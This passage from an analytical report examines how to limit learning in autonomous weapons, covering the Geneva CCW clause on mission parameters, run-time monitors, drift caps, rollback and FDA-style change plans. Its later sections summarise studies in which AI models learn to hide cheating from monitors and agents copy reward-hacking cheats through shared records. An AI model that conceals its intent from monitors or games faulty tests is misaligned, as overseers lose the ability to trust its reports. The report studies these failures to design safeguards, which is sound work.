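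| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable: people choose the area but may not intervene after launch |
| No way to stop it once it starts | No, if an operator can recall it |
| Killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No: it looks for radars |
| Learning that exceeds human expectations | Yes, if nobody foresaw the waiting |

A weapon with all five features would attack anything, learn unpredictably and be impossible to stop. Few armies would want one, because it would endanger their own troops, so China would give up very little by banning it. A developer could also exempt a weapon from the ban by adding a recall command, without limiting what the weapon learns.

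The paper's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A munition that loses its radio link over enemy territory doesn't meet that condition, but it isn't unacceptable either, because it still looks for radars. Most of the weapons that governments argue about fall into the large gap the paper leaves between the two categories.

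The paper also doesn't specify whose expectations count, or who must approve what a weapon has learned. If a developer wrote in the manual that the munition "may alter its timing, altitude and direction of approach", hardly any tactic would be unexpected, but the people living where it strikes would be no better protected. McFarland and Assaad's condition for periodic reviews avoids this problem by requiring reviewers to examine what the weapon could learn and judge whether that would be lawful.

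The text is a working paper in a negotiation, so it doesn't bind China or anyone else. China doesn't seem to have published an instruction to its own forces comparable to the American directive. The paper is therefore evidence of what China would accept in a treaty, but only weak evidence of what the Chinese military allows its weapons to learn.

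## The Geneva clause on real-time machine learning

China wrote its list of five features for talks in Geneva, where diplomats have since negotiated a sentence about weapons that learn while in use. Under the draft of 18 December 2025, states should make sure that an autonomous weapon can't significantly change its own "mission parameters" unless a human intervenes. That would stop the radar-hunting munition from extending its search to the next valley on its own, but probably not from learning to wait until vehicles park.

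### A forum where one state can block a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts later replaced these meetings. National delegations make the group's decisions, which observers such as the ICRC and Human Rights Watch can't block, though they may speak.

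Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether that instrument would be a binding treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" of these elements and revised it after each round of talks.

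Consensus means that a text passes only if no delegation objects, so one state can remove a sentence by refusing to accept any report that contains it. Delegations often have to accept vague wording to keep a sentence at all. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, records a Pakistani delegate recalling that in 2023 the group sat until one or two in the morning while delegates were asked "Can you live with it?", and that they ended up deleting almost everything.

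### From the December draft to the adopted report

In September 2025, 42 countries declared that the group's full draft of 12 May was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The revised version of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists five measures for keeping lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under human judgement and control. Under the third, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including changes made "through real-time machine learning". The group's consensus on this wording was only provisional, since delegations could reopen any part until they had agreed on the whole.

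The Chair presented observers with changes to the rolling text at an online consultation on 28 January 2026, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026).

There are good reasons to object to "significantly". If a weapon limited to ten engagements carries out an eleventh, it has exceeded the limit by only 10 per cent, but nobody authorised the extra attack. Small changes can also add up. Suppose a weapon may search 100 square kilometres and its updates enlarge that area by 3 per cent after each mission. No single update looks significant, but after 24 missions the area has doubled. Governments don't want every rounding error to count as a breach, but they can build a tolerance into the limit itself, for example by allowing a search area of 100 square kilometres with a margin of 50 metres at the edge.

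According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Chair circulated another version on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July. Paragraph 36 of the July draft listed four measures of control instead of five and no longer included the restriction to military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the four remaining measures in full detail. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. Although the ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable weapons, it did not ask in this paper for a limit on learning new methods of attack.

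On 1 September, Human Rights Watch told the group that paragraph 36 included assurances that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters" (Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). This is stricter than the December wording because it omits "significantly" and covers target parameters as well as mission parameters. The difference may reflect changes in the July draft or Human Rights Watch's interpretation.

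The Chair presented a revised draft two days later. He said that paragraph 37(d), probably the same clause renumbered, contained mainly stylistic changes. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that the text now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The revised draft therefore probably forbade a change only if it was material.

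Another United Nations transcript shows that India was satisfied with the three paragraphs before paragraph 37 but wanted more discussion of the measures in paragraph 37, partly so that armed forces could apply them. The parties dealt with these paragraphs that evening in informal consultations, and there is no public record of who asked for which words.

### What survived on 4 September

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The best public evidence of the clause's final form is a statement Türkiye made a few hours earlier. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate understood paragraph 36(d) to permit "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. A clause on mission parameters was therefore still in the draft that day, and it very probably appears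 in the adopted report.

It is less certain that the reference to machine learning survived. Türkiye's statement doesn't mention learning. The Chair's description of the changes as mainly stylistic suggests that the reference was still there on 3 September, but delegations continued to negotiate after that. In October, 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article, reported that wording on human control and protection had dropped out of the UN text. The exact wording of paragraph 36 is therefore best taken from the adopted report rather than the December draft.

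The reference to machine learning matters less than the scope of "mission parameters", which affects far more weapons. The word "including" makes machine learning one example of a forbidden change. A weapon that enlarges its own search area without human intervention has modified a mission parameter, whether it did so by updating a neural network, consulting a memory of past attacks or following an "if-then" rule. The example is still useful because it rules out the excuse that learning is part of a weapon's normal operation. If the group deleted it, a government might also argue that the group wanted to allow learning.

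Türkiye's statement and Human Rights Watch's reading don't necessarily conflict. Human Rights Watch was describing who may change the parameters, while Türkiye was describing what a weapon may do within them. For example, a person can set the search area and let the munition navigate within it. The two conflict only over a change, such as waiting until vehicles park, that one side regards as a new parameter and the other as an autonomous function within the old ones.

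Türkiye's understanding doesn't bind anyone else. However, the Chair agreed to put it on record and no other delegation responded when he invited further comments, so a government that wants a narrow reading can cite it.

### A separate duty to review modifications

Under another provision of the December draft, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects, to make sure that the weapon still complies with international humanitarian law. The provision doesn't specify who or what makes the modification, so it could cover changes that a weapon makes to itself by learning.

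The clause was nearly removed, as some delegations wanted to delete it or merge it with the duty to review new weapons. On 2 September, Ukraine replied that the clause was a separate duty because it covers changes to existing weapons, and called it an important safeguard against misuse. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it, according to the United Nations transcript.

Britain proposed that only changes with a "material impact" should need a review, because lawyers who review weapons already use that standard. Mozambique also preferred "material", while Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about "substantial". The choice of word matters because "significant" and "substantial" lead people to measure the size of a change, whereas a change is material if it could alter the reviewer's conclusion.

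Suppose a radar vehicle drives at 30 kilometres an hour towards a village 1 kilometre away. If the munition strikes within 90 seconds of a match, the vehicle has travelled at most 750 metres and is still on open road. If the munition learns to wait two minutes, the vehicle has reached the village. The extra 30 seconds is a small change, but it would be material to anyone assessing the danger to civilians. Even a ten-minute delay might not be material in an empty desert.

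The provision was still in the revised draft of 3 September, when Peru welcomed reviews of modified systems. The duty to conduct legal reviews ended up in paragraph 37, which uses "must" where the December draft used "should". Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, recorded its understanding that each state would carry out these reviews according to its own legal obligations. The change to "must" may therefore add little for states that don't accept a duty to conduct reviews.

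For learning weapons, the review provision is broader than the clause on mission parameters because it covers engagement and effects. The munition that waits would need a review even if its search area, list of targets and number of attacks stayed the same. But the December wording doesn't require the weapon to stop attacking while a review is pending, and nobody can start a review before noticing the change. The clause on mission parameters would work earlier, since it requires states to ensure that the weapon cannot make the change by itself.

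### What the Review Conference decided

The report then went to the convention's Review Conference, held about every five years. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the report for not reflecting all the group's progress, but described it as good enough to start negotiations.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two main proposed timetables. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. In late October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

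But the conference, which met from 16 November, needed consensus, and its members did not agree to negotiate a protocol. They decided that the expert group would go on drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether those rules should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to American and Russian opposition.

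The clause on mission parameters is not legally binding. It is one of a set of elements that governments accepted as a basis for further work, and several governments stressed in September that they were not negotiating a treaty. A state that fields a munition with no limits on its learning breaks no obligation under the clause, though it may still break the existing laws of war. Delegations have until 2028 to improve the wording.

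### Is a method of attack a mission parameter?

The December draft does not define "mission parameters". The best clue is the measure just before the clause, under which states should limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. These are the most natural limits to set for a mission, and they do not include the method of attack. If the drafters had meant the clause to cover the method, they could easily have added it to that list.

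"Mission parameters" could be read more broadly as whatever people decide for a particular mission, and a commander may well decide on a method. If the orders require the munition to attack on open ground within 90 seconds of a match, the place and timing limit the mission as much as the search area does. The December draft does not rule out this reading, because the word "includes" leaves the list open.

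But the broader reading protects only what someone has specified. If the orders are to "attack mobile air-defence radars in this valley for six hours", a munition that learns to wait does not change them. Türkiye's understanding, particularly its mention of navigation and self-protection, also supports the narrow reading. A munition that learns to approach low over houses to avoid enemy fire is navigating and protecting itself, but it has also adopted a new method of attack.

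So a method of attack is probably not a mission parameter unless people have made it one. The clause would then apply to the five kinds of update roughly as follows:

| What the update changes | Example | Would the December clause prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of an authorised target | The munition recognises dusty radar vehicles better | No |
| The target profile | It starts to match trucks that park beside radars | Probably, but a developer could dispute it |
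| Execution within an approved method | It corrects better for crosswind | No |
| The method of attack | It waits until vehicles park | No, unless the orders specify the method |
| The constraints or the goal | It searches the next valley | Yes, if the change is significant |

The clause rightly leaves crosswind corrections alone, but better recognition of radars still needs testing for false alarms. The second row is more open to dispute than it should be, because the mission file may still list "radar vehicles" as the only permitted target after the model has begun to match trucks. A developer could then argue that the type of target hasn't changed and the model is just making more mistakes. Human Rights Watch's version is less open to this argument because it also reserves changes to the target parameters for humans.

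The last row also raises a difficulty. A new search area is easy to detect, but a change in what the software counts as success may not alter any listed limit. Suppose the munition was meant to destroy radars and now counts any radar that goes silent as a success. Its area, targets and number of attacks stay the same. A mission's goal is surely one of its parameters in the ordinary sense, but the draft's list doesn't include it.

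Other rules would still apply to the munition that waits, so the gap does not leave learned tactics entirely free. The December draft prohibits the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it requires states to ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. A commander who knows that the munition may change its timing, but not when or where it would then strike, could hardly meet that standard near a village. But these rules depend on a judgement about effects, which a commander unaware of the new tactic will get wrong. A limit on the method would stop the munition from adopting the tactic.

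### "By the system" and "without human intervention"

The clause covers modifications "by the system", but the munition's updates may come from a server that collects the results of earlier attacks. The clause covers these updates if the server is part of the weapon system. If it isn't, a manufacturer could say that the clause doesn't apply, even though no person approved the update.

The final report makes that excuse harder to defend. It describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas the December draft required them to be "functionally integrated". The Chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it could cover much looser networks of sensors, software and weapons. On that reading, a server that supplies a munition with its model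 could well belong to the system.

The description also limits the clause to learning systems that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. A jammer that only interrupts radio signals, or a cyber-defence agent that only removes malicious software, would normally fall outside it. These are among the systems with the strongest case for learning during a mission.

"Without human intervention" is a weak test if any action by a person counts as intervention, even pressing "accept" without knowing what an update changes. A stricter reading would require the person to approve the particular change after learning how it affects the weapon's behaviour. Approval in advance could also be enough if it had clear limits. For example, a commander who allows a munition to extend its search by up to 2 kilometres has in effect set a larger search area, and can judge the danger to civilians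 across all of it.

The word "cannot" makes the clause more demanding, because the weapon's design has to prevent it from changing its parameters on its own. Telling operators to watch for changes would not be enough. However, the measure says only that states "should" ensure this, so a state that ignores it has failed to follow a recommendation.

### A line that would close the gap

The drafters could cover new methods by adding one sentence to the clause:

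*For this purpose, mission parameters include the target profile and the approved methods of attack.*

The munition could still learn to recognise its authorised targets better and correct for crosswind. It could no longer start attacking trucks, or waiting until vehicles park, unless a person approved the change. The word "approved" also gives people a reason to describe the method beforehand, because a weapon with no approved method would not be permitted to attack.

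For the clause to work, it needs a definition of "method of attack" that covers the tactic, the sequence of actions, the timing and the choice of weapon or effect. Without one, a developer could describe a two-minute delay as just part of carrying out an existing method, or a campaigner could object to every movement of a steering fin. "Material" would be a better qualifier than "significantly" because the same delay can be harmless in a desert and dangerous beside a village.

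The extra sentence would leave a weapon considerable freedom to respond to an enemy, which armed forces might say it needs. Choosing between approved methods doesn't modify any of them. People could approve a dive from any direction over open ground, and the munition could pick the direction with the best chance of a hit. A missile interceptor with a frozen model could choose when to fire within the range of timings its testers had examined. Only a method outside the approved set would have to wait for a human decision.

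A more serious weakness is that a government could approve "any method that is effective against the target". The clause would then limit nothing, much as a vague manual could defeat China's test of human expectations. The duty to review weapons partly remedies this, because reviewers would have to ask whether every method covered by the approval would be lawful where the army intends to use the weapon. If the targets were vehicles that park in villages, some of those methods would almost certainly be unlawful.

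The expert group could add the sentence before 2028, but only if none of the convention's 128 parties objects. A defence ministry could add it to its own weapons directive without needing their agreement.

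## How limits on learning can be built and checked

A rule might let a munition learn to recognise radars better but not to attack them in new ways. Such a rule is useful only if engineers can build a munition that follows it and testers can confirm that it does. Engineers can freeze part of the software, restrict the munition's actions, cap how far its behaviour may change, keep what it learned out of use until a person approves it, or restore an older version. Each method stops only some changes.

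### Freezing the part that chooses the attack

The simplest design puts recognition and attack planning in separate modules and lets only recognition learn. In the radar-hunting munition, the recognition module would turn camera images into a score for "radar vehicle", and a frozen planning module would use that score to decide when and how to dive. Updates could change the score but not the planner's parameters.

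Testers can easily check that the planner is still frozen by computing a short digital fingerprint of its parameters before the mission and again later. If even one parameter has changed, the fingerprints will differ. The munition's software can run the same check before each attack and keep the warhead locked if the fingerprints don't match.

But a frozen module can still behave differently when its inputs change. Suppose the planner starts a dive once the score has stayed above 0.9 for five seconds, and both moving and parked radar vehicles score 0.95. An update then trains the recognition module on new images, mostly of parked vehicles. Parked vehicles now score 0.98, but moving ones only 0.85. The munition will therefore follow each moving vehicle until it parks and then dive on it. It has acquired the waiting tactic even though the planner is unchanged and its fingerprint still matches.

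After every recognition update, testers have to run the whole munition through recorded scenes and check whether what, when and where it attacks has changed. Engineers also have to freeze or erase any stored record of which approaches worked. If a single network turns images directly into steering commands, there is no separate planner to freeze.

### Checking each action against an approved set

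A run-time monitor is a separate component that does not learn. It checks each action the learning software proposes against a set of approved actions before the munition carries it out. If the action is outside the set, the monitor substitutes a fallback, such as climbing and resuming the search. The learning software can be very complicated, because safety depends mainly on the monitor, which may be a short list of fixed rules that testers can examine thoroughly.

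The safety system on the X-62A test aircraft works roughly like this. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft, offers a precedent for how people might choose the approved set. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission before each deployment and prepares several "packages" of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate later. These packages aren't learned, but the procedure would suit a learning weapon because the people who approve the set know where the ship is going. An army could similarly prepare one package for empty desert, where a munition may wait indefinitely, and a stricter one for farmland with villages.

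A monitor can enforce only what it can measure. Altitude, position and elapsed time are easy to measure. A rule against diving near civilians requires a way to detect them, and if the detector learns, the monitor is no longer independent of the learning. A stored map of buildings is cruder but doesn't change during the mission. The action the monitor falls back on also has to be safe, which is not always possible. A drone that climbs away may run out of power over a town, and an interceptor that holds its fire may let a missile through.

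Monitors can also become less reliable if the system learns from their decisions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites two experiments on how models learn to conceal cheating. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor detected cheating on coding tasks by reading an AI model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. In a 2026 experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, models learned similar concealment when the researchers penalised only their final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

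These experiments give strong reason to worry about monitors that rely on the learning system's own account, such as its stated confidence or its reason for choosing a target. They give less reason to worry about monitors that measure physical actions, because a drone can't disguise its altitude as easily as a language model can rewrite its reasoning. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the monitor's decisions out of the data the system learns from. The system will then keep proposing forbidden actions, but it won't learn how to get them past the monitor.

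### How permitted actions add up to a new method

A more basic weakness of an approved set is that a sequence of permitted actions can amount to a method nobody approved. Suppose the munition is allowed to keep tracking for ten seconds, circle, descend, change its direction of approach, dive, or abort, and reviewers consider each action acceptable. The munition could still learn to wait by choosing to keep tracking twelve times in a row, and the monitor would approve every action. Those two minutes may be long enough for a radar vehicle to reach a village.

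Testers can't try every sequence of actions. Six possible actions over twelve steps give about 2.2 billion sequences, and the effect of each also depends on traffic and terrain.

Engineers can give the monitor a memory, so that it blocks any dive more than 90 seconds after the first match. But the learning software might then learn to break off, lose the vehicle and match it again, which restarts the clock. To prevent this, the monitor has to keep timing from the first match even after the vehicle is lost, so it needs a reliable way to recognize the same vehicle.

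Limits usually work better when they restrict the result of an attack rather than the steps leading to it. If the monitor blocks every dive within 200 metres of a building on its map, the munition can't attack a vehicle parked beside a mapped house, even through a sequence of steps that nobody foresaw. The rule doesn't prevent other kinds of harm that nobody foresaw, or protect a camp for displaced families built after the army made the map.

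The strictest option is to approve whole sequences, for example "match the radar, approach over open ground, dive within 90 seconds, otherwise abort". The munition could learn which approved sequence works best but couldn't recombine their parts. Testers could examine each sequence properly. This option is also the closest engineering equivalent of the "approved methods of attack" that drafters could add to the Geneva clause. However, an enemy who has watched enough attacks will know which sequences are on the list.

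Monitors on individual drones don't cover attacks that combine the actions of several drones. If two drones together drive a convoy into a village, each drone's monitor checks only that drone's part of the attack. A monitor for the whole group would need reliable communications, which jamming often prevents.

### A cap on drift, in numbers

Engineers can also limit how far a system's behaviour moves from that of the version people reviewed. One measure is total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from some choices to others. To calculate it, testers put both versions in the same situation, list the probability of each choice, add up the sizes of the differences and halve the total. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions never make the same choice.

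Suppose each update may change the probabilities by at most 0.01. The total change after several updates can't be larger than the sum of the individual changes, so for *n* updates:

distance from the reviewed version ≤ 0.01 × *n*

With an overall limit of 0.05, learning must stop after five updates until someone has reviewed the result. For a munition that has just matched a moving radar vehicle, the largest permitted drift towards waiting would look like this:

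| Version | Keeps tracking | Dives | Aborts | Distance from the reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 |
| After 1 update | 6% | 89% | 5% | 0.01 |
| After 5 updates, when the review is due | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.05 |
| After 80 updates, if there were no overall limit | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.80 |

The cap stops the drift while the munition still dives 85 per cent of the time. It may stop learning earlier than necessary, because some updates partly undo others, so the true distance may be less than 0.05. Engineers already use similar limits on each step of reinforcement learning to keep training stable.

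The cap works only if reviewers examine each request closely. If they approve every request without doing so, and each approval makes the latest version the new starting point, the munition could have moved the full 0.80 after sixteen approvals.

A change that is small for one decision can also be large over a mission. Suppose the reviewed version never approaches low over houses, but the updated version does so 5 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.05, which is within the limit. If the munition makes this choice once a minute and each choice is independent, the chance that it will approach over houses at least once in an hour is:

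1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Even a single update of 0.01 gives a 45 per cent chance over the same hour. Keeping the hourly chance below 5 per cent would mean limiting this approach to about 1 in every 1,200 choices, which would leave the munition almost nothing to learn.

Distance in behaviour doesn't measure harm either. Over empty desert, the distance is 0.05 if a munition switches 5 per cent of its dives from a northern approach to an eastern one. It is also 0.05 if a munition that always aborted when people stood near the target now dives in 5 per cent of those cases. A simple cap on distance treats the two changes as equal, and it would also stop a munition from aborting more often. Designers could allow more drift towards aborting than towards attacking, at least for weapons that do no harm when they abort.

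A drift cap based on an average can miss the worst changes. Suppose testers compare two versions in 1,000 scenes, 10 of which have people beside the vehicle. In those 10 scenes, the old version always aborts and the new one always dives, while the versions behave identically in the other 990. The average distance is 0.01, so the update passes. The cap should therefore apply to each scene separately, and the test set should include many rare and dangerous scenes. Even then, a drift cap is more useful for deciding when people should review a new version than as evidence that the version is safe.

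### Holding back an update, or going back to the old version

A system that records what it learns without acting on it, as in one setting of NATO's proposed cyber-defence agent, can't adopt a new method during the mission. A person must later make the difficult decision whether to release what it learned. Feldman and colleagues recommend that military models keep a record that people can trace from inputs to actions. It would also help to run the candidate version beside the approved one, without letting it act, and log every case in which the two would have acted differently. An officer could then check, say, forty cases on a map instead of facing a million changed parameters that no officer could examine.

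Rollback means restoring the reviewed version after the system has changed. The munition keeps a copy of that version in memory that the learning software can't alter, and switches back to it when, for example, the approval expires or the monitor has blocked too many actions. The munition must be able to switch without outside help. Kott and colleagues want a remote controller to be able to observe and direct the cyber agent and update its software, but they accept that contact will often be impossible. A munition could restore the reviewed version automatically after an hour without a valid message.

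An enemy could exploit that rule by jamming the link for an hour, which would force the whole fleet back to a version whose weaknesses the enemy may already know. The old version may also be worse for civilians if the update had corrected a fault. An army therefore needs a second fallback, such as stopping all attacks, for cases where neither version is acceptable.

Rollback also depends on a person or a monitoring system noticing the problem. A munition that learns to wait until vehicles park may hit more targets and trigger no alarm. Operators would then have no reason to restore the old version until someone investigated the damage, and restoring it at that point could only prevent later strikes.

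### The American plan for changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must similarly decide which changes a manufacturer may make to medical software without seeking approval again. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

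FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the 2025 version keeps them. The first lists the specific changes, and the 2024 version recommends keeping this list short. For each change, the manufacturer says whether software or people will make it, how often, and whether it will reach every device or only some. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against pass marks set in advance, and delivering the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and all the changes together.

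Under the protocol, testers compare a new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This would catch small changes that add up, such as 40 shifts of one degree each in a munition's approach. The manufacturer must also keep the test data away from the developers. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and doesn't release the change.

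One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. After one round of retraining, the manufacturer finds the model can also predict instability before it starts. The new version detects as many emergencies as before, and the prediction could save lives. The manufacturer still needs a new authorisation to offer predictions, because the plan contains no method for testing them.

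In another example, the plan covers software that finds misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays. The manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to find collapsed lungs, which it does equally well. Adding this function also requires a new application. The agency treats doing a new job differently from doing the approved job better, even when the new job looks beneficial and the test scores are good.

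A plan for the radar-hunting munition might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the munition |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Better recognition of three listed radar types in dust and snow; crosswind correction within a fixed range |
| Tests of recognition | At least the original detection rate, with no more false matches for any listed type of civilian vehicle |
| Tests of behaviour | No unapproved change in when, where or how the munition attacks, in recorded scenes that include villages |
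| Comparison | Both the version that reviewers first approved and the latest one |
| If a version fails | The army records the failure and keeps the approved version |
| Any other change | A new review |

Such a plan could meet McFarland and Assaad's condition for periodic reviews, and a lawyer near the front would then have specific terms to check.

The FDA precedent supports retraining between missions much more strongly than learning in the field. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but it notes that this adds complexity and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on automatic updates. *AEGIS*, a paper on medical AI unrelated to the naval system, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. By June 2026, the agency had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

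*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The manufacturer introduced the new version under an authorised plan. It had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. Testers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. An army could follow all these steps when updating a recognition model.

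Copying the conditions would be harder. Doctors often learn the correct diagnosis eventually, whereas an army may never find out what a burnt-out vehicle was carrying. Enemies, unlike patients, may also change their appearance to confuse the software. The agency can enforce its plans because a manufacturer that departs from one risks having its devices seized. Few armies answer to an outside body with that kind of power over their weapons.

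Even medical regulators have trouble noticing slow deterioration. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event, so it doesn't appear in the agency's database of adverse events. An army that waited for incident reports would miss it too, which is a good reason to schedule tests even when nobody has complained.

The European Union is moving towards similar plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that they would cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible for innovative devices. This restriction is a drawback for medical devices, but for weapons it is closer to the purpose of the limit, because a method of attack that nobody foresaw is what people should examine first. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI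 Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A defence ministry would have to specify this in its own plans.

### Why aviation regulators start with frozen models

Civil aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and treats learning AI as a separate problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning applies to models that developers freeze before approval.

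The main difference from the medical plan, which can cover a range of future versions, is that aviation regulators have concentrated on approving one fixed version and treating a retrained model as a design change. This is partly because the consequences come faster in aviation. A doctor can often question a strange result from diagnostic software, but a pilot may have seconds to correct an aircraft, and the time to correct a munition in its final dive is closer to the pilot's.

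Aviation engineers use run-time monitors to contain software too complex to test completely. The monitor switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the complex one approaches a limit. This works well for altitude or speed, because engineers can define the limit and usually know how to recover. A weapon's monitor would also have to protect people on the ground, and no simple instrument measures the danger to them. Armies could fairly easily copy aviation's combination of a frozen model and an independent monitor, but the monitor would give them less assurance than it gives an airline.

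### When one system's shortcut spreads through a fleet

All these limits are harder to apply to a fleet whose members share what they learn. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them using the same OpenAI model, to test how bad behaviour spreads. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to rig the result. They could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test required.

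When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents behaved differently because of what they read in the shared record. The models' parameters never changed, so freezing them would not have prevented any of this behavior. Any limit on learning in a fleet therefore has to cover shared records as well as model updates.

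Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. This suggests that marking a bad tactic as withdrawn isn't enough for a fleet, and that a rollback should erase it from every unit's memory. Vaid didn't test whether erasing a cheat stops it from spreading.

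Indirect evidence suggests that clearing the memory helps. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread only if they came early. In a smaller experiment, after a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it.

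For munitions, the equivalent of an "accepted" label might be an automatic report that a radar went silent. If one munition silences a radar by waiting until its crew parks in a village, the network could record the attack as a success and share it with all the others as an example.

The comparison is limited because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly a bad method can spread than of how often one would arise. They apply most directly to planning software built on language models, since a small recognition network doesn't take other systems' work as input. The spread also isn't inevitable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats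 far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Using several different models might stop a bad method from reaching every unit. Feldman and colleagues recommend this because a single shared model is a single point of failure, but it would multiply the testing. It takes less work to keep each new entry out of the shared record until the entry has passed tests that the fleet has never encountered. Testers can check this precaution by planting a forbidden tactic in a simulated fleet's record and counting how many units adopt it.
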